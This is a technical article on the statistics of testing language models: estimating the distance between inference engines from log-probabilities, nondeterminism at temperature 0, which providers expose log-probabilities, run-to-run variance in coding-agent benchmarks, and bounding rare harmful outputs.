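If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the probability of the answer is their product, 0.09. For longer answers, the product soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Some APIs return these log-probabilities, or "logprobs".

Anyone with the weights can compute this number for any given output, but can't list the whole distribution. Qwen models have a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, and their developers recommend choosing only among the 20 most likely at each step. That still leaves 20⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁵⁰, possible outputs of 500 tokens. One run of the model gives the next-token probabilities after one prefix, and the number of prefixes grows twentyfold with each token.

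Because of the no-cloning theorem, nobody can stop a quantum program halfway, save its state and continue from it a thousand times. For a language model, the prefix is the saved state, and because it is ordinary text, a tester can copy, edit and submit it as often as needed. Theorists call this a prefix query. P(x) is also easy to compute, because a computer that can run a model to write an answer can also run it to find the answer's probability. For Sycamore's hardest circuits, computing P(x) was infeasible.

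### Estimating distance from likelihood ratios

Total variation distance is the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over all outputs that are more probable under P than under Q. Dividing each term by P(x), and weighting it by P(x) again, turns the sum into an average over draws from P:

TV = average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)), with x drawn from P

Price and colleagues estimate this average directly:

1. Draw N outputs from the first engine.
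2. Compute the log-probability of each output under both engines.
3. Give an output the value 1 − Q(x)/P(x) if it is less probable under the second engine, and 0 otherwise.
4. Average the N values.

For example, let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Heads is more probable under Q, so it counts as 0. Tails has a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so it counts as 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Half of P's tosses land tails, so the average is 0.1, which is the correct distance.

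Every value lies between 0 and 1, so a standard inequality limits how far the average can stray. To be within ε of the true distance with probability 1 − δ, the tester needs

N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

outputs. That is 150 outputs for an error of at most 0.1 with 90% probability, and about 15,000 for an error of at most 0.01. Neither the number of possible outputs nor their length appears in the formula.

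The cross-entropy score for Sycamore had the same advantage, but a program could get a perfect score while sampling from the wrong distribution. The likelihood-ratio estimate doesn't have this weakness because it uses the probabilities of both distributions. Google's team could calculate the output probabilities of an ideal processor, but nobody could look up those of the real one.

### The cost of each kind of access

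Price and colleagues count prefix queries, each submitting one prefix to one engine. They compare three kinds of access. With sample access, a query returns one randomly chosen next token. With exact access, it returns the probabilities of all next tokens. With noisy access, it returns probabilities that vary a little from one query to the next. The table gives the number of queries sufficient to estimate the distance to within ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

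| Access | Queries | n = 1,000, K = 20, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token samples | n²K/ε² | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Exact probabilities | n/ε² | 10⁵ |
| Noisy probabilities | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 1.4 × 10⁵ if σ = 0.019 |

K is the largest number of tokens that can follow any prefix with nonzero probability. If an engine chooses among the 20 most likely tokens, K is slightly more than 20 in practice, because numerical noise moves tokens in and out of that list. Price and colleagues found that the number of different tokens in the list over repeated queries exceeded 20 by 3% to 10%.

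The noise level σ is the typical relative error of one returned probability. More exactly, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of (returned probability)/(true probability), averaged over tokens drawn from the true distribution. The "true" probability is the average over many queries. Noise starts to be the main factor in how many queries are needed when nσ² exceeds 1. For n = 1,000 tokens, this happens at a relative error of about 3%.

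The third formula includes the other two as special cases. Setting σ to 0 gives the formula for exact access. A sampled token can be treated as a very noisy set of probabilities, with 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The average of these sets over many queries is correct, and σ² is at most K − 1, which gives the first formula.

Testing with samples takes so many queries because the tester has to estimate each token's probability by counting. The relative errors build up along the output, so the number of samples at each position must grow as nK to keep the probability of the whole output roughly right. With n positions, one output takes about n²K queries. Repeating this for 1/ε² outputs would give the formula in the table, but rough probability estimates bias the estimated distance. Removing the bias by measuring every output more precisely would raise the total to n²K/ε⁴, or 2 × 10¹¹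 in the example. Price and colleagues avoid most of this increase by measuring many outputs roughly and a few precisely, then using the precise ones to correct the average.

Two billion queries is still a large improvement. The best earlier algorithm needed about n³m/ε⁵ queries, where m is the vocabulary size, or 1.5 × 10¹⁹ with Qwen's vocabulary. A tester who can only collect finished outputs, without choosing prefixes, needs on the order of √k samples, which is far too many for text of this length.

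With exact access, n/ε² queries is also the minimum, up to a constant factor. The proof uses pairs of distributions in which any difference appears only at the last token of a long path. Checking one path for a difference takes about n queries and gives as much information as one coin toss, so the 1/ε² law sets the number of paths to check. With samples, the proven minimum is only about nK/(ε² log K), or 7 × 10⁵ queries in the example. The 20,000-fold gap between the first two rows is therefore a gap between the best known methods, and a better algorithm might narrow it.

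The gap is large in experiments too. On an artificial pair of distributions with a known distance, reaching an error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many queries with samples as with exact probabilities. Real text is harder to test with samples because it contains rare tokens. In the typical 500-token story, the least likely token had a probability of about 0.0008, so a tester would need more than 1,000 samples at that position to expect to see it once.

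### Why differences between tokens don't add up

Most engineers who compare two versions of a model use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over draws from P. It is convenient because a tester can measure it one token at a time. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the KL divergence between whole outputs is exactly the sum of the average divergences at each token.

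Total variation distance, unlike KL divergence, doesn't add up across tokens. Suppose each of 500 tokens is a coin toss, fair in one engine and 51% heads in the other. The KL divergence is 0.0002 per token and 0.1 for the whole output, 500 times as much. The total variation distance is 0.01 per token and about 0.18 for the whole output. Adding the per-token distances would give 5, but the distance can't exceed 1. The total is smaller because each heads raises the output's probability under the biased engine relative to the fair one and each tails lowers it, so much of the difference cancels. Calculating what remains requires the ratio of the complete output's probabilities under the two engines.

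A serious drawback of KL divergence is that it becomes infinite if one engine can produce a token that the other excludes, because ln(P/Q) is infinite for that output. This happens easily when both engines keep only their top 20 tokens, since the token in 20th place for one may be in 21st place for the other. Total variation distance counts only the probability of the affected outputs. But Price and colleagues say KL is better for comparing distributions that are far apart, where total variation stays close to 1.

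### vLLM against SGLang

For the main experiment, Price and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, in both engines, sampling from the 20 most likely tokens at temperature 1. They prompted it for a story about a robot learning to paint. Each engine produced 512 continuations of exactly 500 tokens.

Both engines have a built-in function that returns the log-probability of a given text, but it runs different code from the code that generates text. In 37% of SGLang's own stories, this function gave some token a probability of zero, which would mean that SGLang could not have written them. Price and colleagues instead scored each story by replaying it. They let the engine generate as usual, replaced each token it chose with the next token of the story, and recorded the probability the engine had computed for the story's token. No token then had a probability of zero. The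 built-in function would have given a distance of 0.550 instead of 0.586.

Two correct programs can be this far apart because small differences accumulate over many tokens. At a typical token, the log-probabilities from the two engines differ by about 0.05, which is about 5% of the probability. If the differences are roughly independent, they add up like a random walk, reaching about 0.05 × √500, or 1.1, over 500 tokens. A typical story is therefore about three times as probable under one engine as under the other. This does not imply that one engine writes better stories.

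About half of the distance has another cause, the cutoff at 20 tokens. A story that contains a token from outside the other engine's top 20 is impossible there and counts in full. Changing the cutoff changes the result a great deal:

| Tokens kept at each step | Total variation distance | Due to excluded tokens | Due to differing probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
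| 100 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The distance also depended on the prompt, ranging across six prompts from 0.37 for a programming task to 0.59 for the story. Code is more predictable, with an average token probability of 0.70 against 0.54, and the engines' probabilities differ less for tokens that are nearly certain.

Price and colleagues also rescored the same stories in batches of 256 and 1,024 instead of the original 512, which gave distances of 0.363 and 0.423. They present this as a large effect of batch size, but they also changed the cutoff from 20 tokens to 100, and the table shows that a looser cutoff lowers the distance by itself. Much of the drop may therefore come from the cutoff.

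A separate run with 2,000-token outputs gave a distance of 0.68, but that figure is also hard to interpret. The outputs didn't all fit in the graphics processor's memory, so SGLang worked in smaller batches that differed between writing and scoring. It then gave zero probability to at least one token in 52% of its own outputs. The distance between two engines therefore depends on the output length, the cutoff and the serving conditions, and Price and colleagues recommend reporting all three with it.

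If an auditor could compute both engines' probabilities for five such stories, guessing the engine from each story and taking the majority answer would identify it about 94% of the time. A provider that runs the advertised weights in a different engine would therefore fail a test for exact equality almost immediately. This is another reason for audits to use a composite null hypothesis.

### The self-noise floor

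Even a single engine doesn't always return the same probabilities for the same prefix. Price and colleagues measured this noise on five Qwen models with three versions of the attention kernel, the small graphics-processor program that combines information from earlier tokens. The version from Nvidia's cuDNN library was noisy even when it processed a query alone. The other two, FlashAttention-2 and a plain version called "math", varied only when other requests shared the batch.

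Noise inflates the estimated distance. The true distance between an engine and an independent copy of itself is zero, but the two return slightly different probabilities, and the formula counts a difference in either direction as distance. The resulting positive estimate is the self-noise floor. Drawing more outputs doesn't lower this floor, but querying each prefix several times and averaging the probabilities before taking the ratio does.

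Averaging also shows whether a small distance is real. Price and colleagues compared cuDNN with an automatic setting that chooses a kernel. The estimated distance fell with each increase in repeats and stayed on the noise floor, because the automatic setting was choosing cuDNN. Between "math" and FlashAttention-2, the distance levelled off above zero. Single queries could not have distinguished the two cases, because the spread of per-token differences was almost the same in both.

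Noise was a minor problem in the comparison of vLLM and SGLang. Repeated replays in the original batch of 512 varied by about 0.03%. The variation was largest for vLLM in batches of 256, at 1.9%, while SGLang's results at that batch size were bit-for-bit identical. The repeats must also be independent, but they were only approximately so because each query can affect the server's state for the next.

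### Why temperature 0 doesn't give repeatable answers

The same prompt often gives different answers at temperature 0, even though that setting removes the random choice of tokens. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab.

Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Horace He shows that the kernels a language model uses to generate text normally add in a fixed order, and that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time. Many people blame differences between runs on the processor's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time, but that order doesn't normally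 affect the sums when a model generates text.

The order of addition does depend on batch size. A server processes many users' requests together, and its kernels divide long sums differently for large and small batches to keep all the cores busy. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server would return identical answers for identical batches, but a single user can't see or control the rest of the batch, so the answer is random to that user.

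*LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting differences pass from layer to layer and from token to token. These differences change the text only when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. But once one token changes, every later token is generated from a different prefix.

He asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

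On ordinary servers, the 1/p law can't be used even at temperature 0, because a single answer that differs from the reference doesn't prove that the model is different. In He's experiment, no answer made up more than 7.8% of the total, so two answers from the same honest server would differ at least 92% of the time. Hardware noise spoils the inverse test on a quantum computer in the same way.

Batch effects can affect results at any temperature. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats them as shifts in the token probabilities themselves. Batch effects also weaken the assumption that draws are independent, because answers collected within the same minute may share similar batch sizes, and the next day's load may shift the probabilities slightly.

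Kernels that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, solve the problem on a given machine. With them, all 1,000 of He's answers were identical. They are slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 answers in a separate test on a smaller model. The SGLang team built on this work, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with two of SGLang's three attention kernels. In its tests of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

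SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature 0. The user supplies a seed, a number from which the engine generates its random choices, and the same prompt with the same seed always gives the same answer. A tester who wants independent draws must therefore use a different seed for each one.

*DiFR* (2025) notes that such an engine makes it simple to check a provider, because the verifier can rerun the model once and look for an exact match. But this requires the same hardware and software on both sides, and providers use different engines, kernels and processors. Mixture-of-experts models are even harder to check. They send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and because these have limited capacity, a token's route can depend on other users' text in the same batch.

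### Which providers show log-probabilities

A qubit's amplitudes can't be observed directly, but anyone who runs an open model's weights can see all of its probabilities. The provider of a closed model decides whether customers can see them, and providers of the leading closed models now show few or none.

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two can't return log-probabilities. Requests may fail even on models that support them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users of several GPT-5 models reported server errors when they asked for the probabilities of two or more candidate tokens, even with reasoning turned off.

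Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's API. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty. It also ignores seeds. Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject any temperature below 1, so a tester can't set the temperature to 0 to get their most likely answer.

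Google has moved in the same direction. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform and said the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". After the feature stopped working on newer models, a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the change was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. The reply doesn't cover the newer Gemini 4.

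For models that reason before they answer, returning log-probabilities for the visible text would solve only part of the problem. These models write a long series of reasoning tokens, which the provider usually hides or summarizes. The returned log-probabilities are conditional on the reasoning that preceded that one answer, while the answer's overall probability is an average over all the reasoning that could have preceded it. The tester also can't restart the model from the middle of its reasoning, because the prefix would have to include the hidden tokens.

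## Comparing two coding agents on a benchmark

Without log-probabilities, a customer who wants to compare two models has to count results. Benchmarks make this easy for coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit a program until they submit a change. The benchmark gives the agent a bug report, runs automated tests on its change and records a pass or a fail. An attempt may involve hundreds of steps, but it yields a single bit. The customer wants to know whether agent B passes more tasks than agent A.

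Most researchers run each agent once on every task and report the share it solved. If the old version of an agent scores 31% and the new version scores 33%, readers can't tell whether the new one is better without knowing how much the old version's score varies from run to run.

### 60,000 attempts at 500 tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects that is no longer useful for measuring frontier models. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding), and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results, and at two temperatures, the recommended one and 0. Each of the twelve resulting configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times.

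Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation across runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is the better measure of noise because the gap between best and worst grows with the number of runs.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time, and by at least 3 points about one time in six. A rise from 31% to 33% between two single runs is therefore very weak evidence of progress.

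Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, since batch effects on the server still change some tokens. In one task, two runs of Qwen at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens before one proposed searching for a particular class and the other proposed checking the source code. One run went straight to a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

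The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six comparisons and lower in none. But with ten runs on each side, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the differences was that large. The experiment therefore shows that the noise persists at temperature 0, but not that it grows. Temperature did affect the agent's performance. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

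### The number of runs

To compare two agents on the same 500 tasks, a tester can treat each full run as one draw and average n runs per agent. The 1/δ² law for two samples then gives

n = 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² σ²/δ²

where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and δ is the true difference between the agents. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, this is 15.7σ²/δ² runs of each agent. The table uses the lowest, median and highest values of σ that Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

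| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1 run | 4 runs | 6 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |

At the median σ, running each agent once gives at least 80% power only for differences of about 6 points or more. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other, a difference large enough to detect without repeated runs.

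The formula assumes that the tester knows σ. If the tester instead estimates σ from four runs of each agent, and uses a t-test to account for the error in that estimate, the power to detect a 3-point difference is about 65% instead of 80%.

Noise of this size also occurs outside coding. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran ten reasoning strategies 30 times each on the same small model. On a question-answering benchmark, the best strategy outscored its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the two strategies is about one run-to-run standard deviation, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 15 runs of each strategy.

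### Variance within tasks and between tasks

All of these counts concern a fixed set of tasks, but a developer choosing an agent usually cares about tasks outside the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Their confidence intervals differ, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

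Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the arithmetic. Imagine that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample from an endless supply. Each task has its own success rate p, the share of attempts that the agent would pass if it tried forever. The variance of a single attempt at a random task then has two parts:

- The within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p). It comes from the agent passing a task on one attempt and failing it on the next.
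- The between-task variance is the variance of p itself. It comes from some tasks being harder than others.

With n tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score as an estimate for new tasks is

(between-task variance + within-task variance/K)/n

Running each task more times reduces only the within-task part of the variance. For pass-or-fail grades, the within-task and between-task parts add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average score.

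The run-to-run standard deviation lets us split the total variance into within-task and between-task parts, because only the within-task part contributes when the same agent repeats the same tasks. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4%, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.0 point, or 0.01. Squaring that and multiplying by the 500 tasks gives a within-task variance of about 0.05. The total variance is 0.314 × 0.686, or about 0.215, which leaves about 0.165 between tasks. Unlimited repeats would therefore remove about a quarter of the variance, reducing the standard error for new tasks only from 2.1 points to 1.8.

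The same calculation for all twelve configurations gives shares from 18% to 93%, with a median of about half, so a quarter is toward the low end. These shares are rough because ten runs give only an imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. A measured standard deviation of 1.0 point is compatible with a true value from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

Comparing runs task by task gives a much better estimate of the within-task variance, and it takes two runs instead of ten. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two runs disagree on that task with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance. Half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree therefore estimates the within-task variance. At a variance of 0.05, the runs would disagree on about 50 of the 500 tasks, give or take 14, which puts the variance between about 0.036 and 0.064.

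Two sets of questions with the same average score can differ greatly in how much answers vary when a question is repeated and how much scores vary between questions. NIST describes one set about reading small tables and another about spotting invalid arguments, with a group of models averaging roughly 83% on each. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. Repeating each question would therefore add less precision to an estimate of performance on new table questions than on new argument questions.

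Miller uses the same split to warn against lowering the temperature to gain precision. Suppose that a model's success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so each success rate becomes 0 or 1. The within-question variance falls to 0, but the between-question variance triples to 1/4. The total variance is still 1/4, and repeating questions can no longer reduce any of it.

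### pass@k and pass^k

An agent's average score depends only on its mean success rate across tasks. One agent might always solve the same 35% of tasks, while another has a 35% chance of solving each task. Their average scores would be the same, so no number of runs would tell them apart by average score, but two other scores can.

The pass@k score is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. The pass^k score is the probability that all k succeed. If the agent passed a task in c of m attempts, that task contributes

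pass@k: 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k: C(c, k)/C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, a task that the agent passed in 8 of 10 attempts contributes 1 to pass@5, because any five attempts include a success. It contributes 56/252, or 0.22, to pass^5.

In one configuration, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%. In five attempts per task, it passed 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). It therefore failed 47.1% every time and got mixed results on the other 37.4%, where it succeeded about half the time. Its success rate differs between tasks, and its results on some tasks also vary between attempts. If every task had the same success rate, pass@5 would be 87.9% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. If the agent always passed or always failed each task, all three scores would be 34.4%.

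Devstral-2 in its better scaffold scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The difference between the last two scores is the 27.1% of tasks with mixed results, so Devstral-2 is both the stronger and the more consistent agent.

Subtracting pass^2 from pass@1 also gives the within-task variance, because pass@1 is the average of p and pass^2 is the average of p², which leaves the average of p(1 − p). Both scores come from the same runs, and a report that included both would let readers work out how much additional repeats could help.

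Which score matters depends on how people use the agent. A programmer with a reliable test suite can run the agent five times and keep a version that works, so pass@5 is relevant. Someone who lets the agent change a live system without review needs it to succeed every time, so pass^5 is the closer measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a best practice document from a group of government AI institutes, notes that the choice between such scores changes what an evaluation measures and recommends that evaluators document it.

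### Paired comparison

When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the variation between tasks cancels. A hard task lowers both scores and an easy one raises both. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task and analyzing the differences. Their variance has a between-task part, ω², plus a within-task part from each agent:

ω² = Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2 Cov(p_A, p_B)

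The more the agents agree about which tasks are hard, the larger the covariance and the smaller ω².

Suppose that both agents solve about 31% of tasks, with the variances worked out for DeepSWE-preview, and that their success rates have a correlation of 0.7 across tasks. Then ω² is 2 × 0.165 × 0.3, or about 0.10, and making only one attempt per task with each agent adds 2 × 0.05. The variance of the difference on one task is therefore about 0.20, compared with about 0.43 if the agents had attempted separate sets of tasks. With 500 tasks per agent, using the same tasks for both reduces the standard error of the difference from 2.9 percentage points to 2.0 without any extra attempts.

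With one attempt per agent at each task, only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails help show which agent is better. In this example, there are about 100 such tasks out of 500. If the agents were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning each of these tasks. Suppose B wins 58 and A wins 42. B's score is then 3.2 points higher, but equally good agents would split the tasks at least that unevenly about 13% of the time. B would have to win 61 to 39, a lead of 4.4 points, for that probability to fall below 5%.

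This calculation needs each agent's result on each task, which many developers don't publish. A reader with just the two overall scores can only make the weaker, unpaired comparison.

### More runs or more tasks

The number of tasks needed to detect a difference δ between two agents follows from the same law:

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K)/δ²

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the agents' within-task variances, and K is the number of attempts each agent makes at each task. In Miller's example, there is no within-question variance, ω² is 1/9, and detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. He derives 1/9 from an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two models, but his formula gives 1/12 for that correlation, which reduces the requirement to 727 questions. A correlation of one third would give 1/9.

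For the two agents in the paired example, the formula gives the smallest difference that 500 tasks can detect with 80% power:

| Runs of each agent | Difference on these 500 tasks | Difference on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 4.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.9 points |

After ten runs, further repeats add almost no evidence about how the agents would compare on new tasks. A paper that reports a significant 2-point gain after ten runs may be right about the benchmark, but the agent that does better on these 500 tasks may not do better on the next 500.

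If each agent gets a fixed number of attempts, B = nK, split into K attempts on each of n tasks, the variance of the difference is (Kω² + σ_A² + σ_B²)/B. This is smallest when K is 1, so it is always better to add new tasks than to repeat old ones, provided that new tasks take no extra effort to obtain. With 5,000 attempts per agent, the smallest detectable difference is 4.1 points for ten runs on each of 500 tasks and 1.8 points for one run on each of 5,000 tasks.

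New tasks are rarely free. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite a benchmark of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label, or about $3,900 per contract. If a new task costs as much as c attempts by each agent, the cheapest design uses

K = √(c(σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω²)

In the example, the two variances are nearly equal, so K is about √c. When a task costs as much as 100 attempts, about ten attempts at each task are worthwhile.

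In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends running several trials per item to measure sampling variation and using a power analysis to choose the number of items. The guidance formally excludes agents, although the network says many of the practices apply to them. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced voluntary draft guidance that does cover agent systems.

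### Unlimited repeats in the ARC-AGI-3 study

The limit on repeats also applies to comparisons between whole programs. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, asked models to write their own harness, or scaffold, and then revise it twice. The harness had to play ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games whose rules an agent must discover. Each model was given its results on five games before revising, and the researchers scored every version on 20 others. They followed 27 lineages, each made up of a first harness and its two revisions.

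The score on the 20 games rose by an average of 2.8 points on a 0–100 scale from the first version to the last, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. This is a weak basis for concluding that the revisions didn't help. The change had a standard deviation of 11.9 points across the 27 lineages, so the average has a standard error of 2.3, and the study had 80% power only to detect an average change of about 6.5 points or more.

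Part of that variation is noise from playing the games. Ten evaluations of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If every harness were equally noisy, removing the noise from both ends of each lineage would lower the standard deviation of the changes from 11.9 to 10.5 points, and the smallest detectable change would be about 5.9 points even with unlimited repeats. If the noise were instead 8 points per evaluation, that limit would be about 2.1 points. Lehmann and Vahdati say they haven't tested the assumption of equal noise.

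Another experiment in the same study supports the higher figure. The researchers evaluated the first and last harness of three lineages three more times, and the spread in the differences between first and last corresponds to noise of about 4 points per evaluation. This is still weak evidence, since one of the three lineages includes the harness they had already measured ten times.

Evaluating every harness ten times instead of once would add about $145,000 and, at that noise level, barely improve the study's power. A study with 126 lineages would cost about $85,000 in all and could detect an average change of 3 points.

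### Tasks that share a source

These calculations treat tasks as independent, but many benchmarks draw them in groups, such as several questions about one passage. An agent that misreads the passage may fail all of them. The usual correction, clustered standard errors, adds the products of deviations from the average score for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

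Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. If answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error of an Anthropic model's score was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

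For planning, a simpler formula assumes groups of equal size. If each group has V tasks and tasks in the same group have correlation ρ, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (V − 1)ρ. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 code repositories. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ from the public results of 129 submissions and found a median of about 0.035. Even this small correlation matters, because the groups are large. With 12 repositories of equal size, V would be about 42 and the variance would rise by a factor of 2.4, so for claims about new repositories the 500 tasks would give about as much information as 200 independent ones. The actual repositories differ in size, which increases the variance further.

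Pairing probably recovers part of it, because two agents facing the same tasks also face the same task difficulty. When Qiu accounted for that difficulty, the median correlation fell to 0.012.

Grouping can add far more error to a score. GSM-Symbolic generates school math problems from templates by changing names and numbers, and results on variants of the same template had a correlation of 0.74. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on a test of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on a test of 100 problems from ten templates. For the ten-template test, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

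Clustered methods need many groups because they estimate the variation between groups from the sample. When Qiu resampled whole repositories, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time for 40 tasks from two repositories, and never for 40 tasks from one. A tester can instead estimate ρ from other agents' results on the same benchmark and widen the ordinary interval by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). This restored coverage to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, and estimating ρ from three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as using ten. The correction works less well for pass@k, and coverage for pass@16 on the ten-template test reached only 76%.

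### Small benchmarks

Most of these formulas also assume that an average score follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues tested this assumption on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval (the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it contained the true rate less often. They recommend other methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

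The usual interval fails most obviously near 0% and 100%. If an agent solves all 20 tasks in a benchmark, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. If it solves 3 of the 20, the interval extends below zero.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems by calculating the standard deviation from each possible success rate p instead of from the observed score. It includes every p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard deviations of p. For 20 successes in 20 tasks, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats all success rates as equally likely is nearly the same.

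The coin calculation for disagreements still works when two agents attempt the same small set of tasks, because it doesn't use a bell curve. Suppose they disagree on five of 20 tasks and B wins all five. B's score is 25 percentage points higher, but a fair coin lands the same way five times in a row with probability 1/16, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level.

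## Harmful outputs that occur once in thousands of draws

An agent that solves 20 of 20 benchmark tasks could still have a true failure rate as high as 16%. Safety testers also look for a perfect record, but they worry about much lower failure rates. If a developer draws 500 outputs from a model and finds none harmful, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs at about 3/500, or 0.6%. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 harmful outputs daily.

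| True rate of harmful outputs | Chance of none in 500 draws | Harmful outputs per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 1 |

The test rules out the first model and has almost no power against the last two. It takes about three million draws with no harmful output to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, therefore expect that events nobody saw during development will become prominent once a model is widely used.

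The limit of 0.6% holds only for the requests the developer tested. It applies to the average rate over similar requests if the developer drew one output for each of 500 requests, but only to a single request if all 500 outputs came from that request. Users will send a different mix of requests. The calculation also assumes the model behaves in use as it does in tests.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

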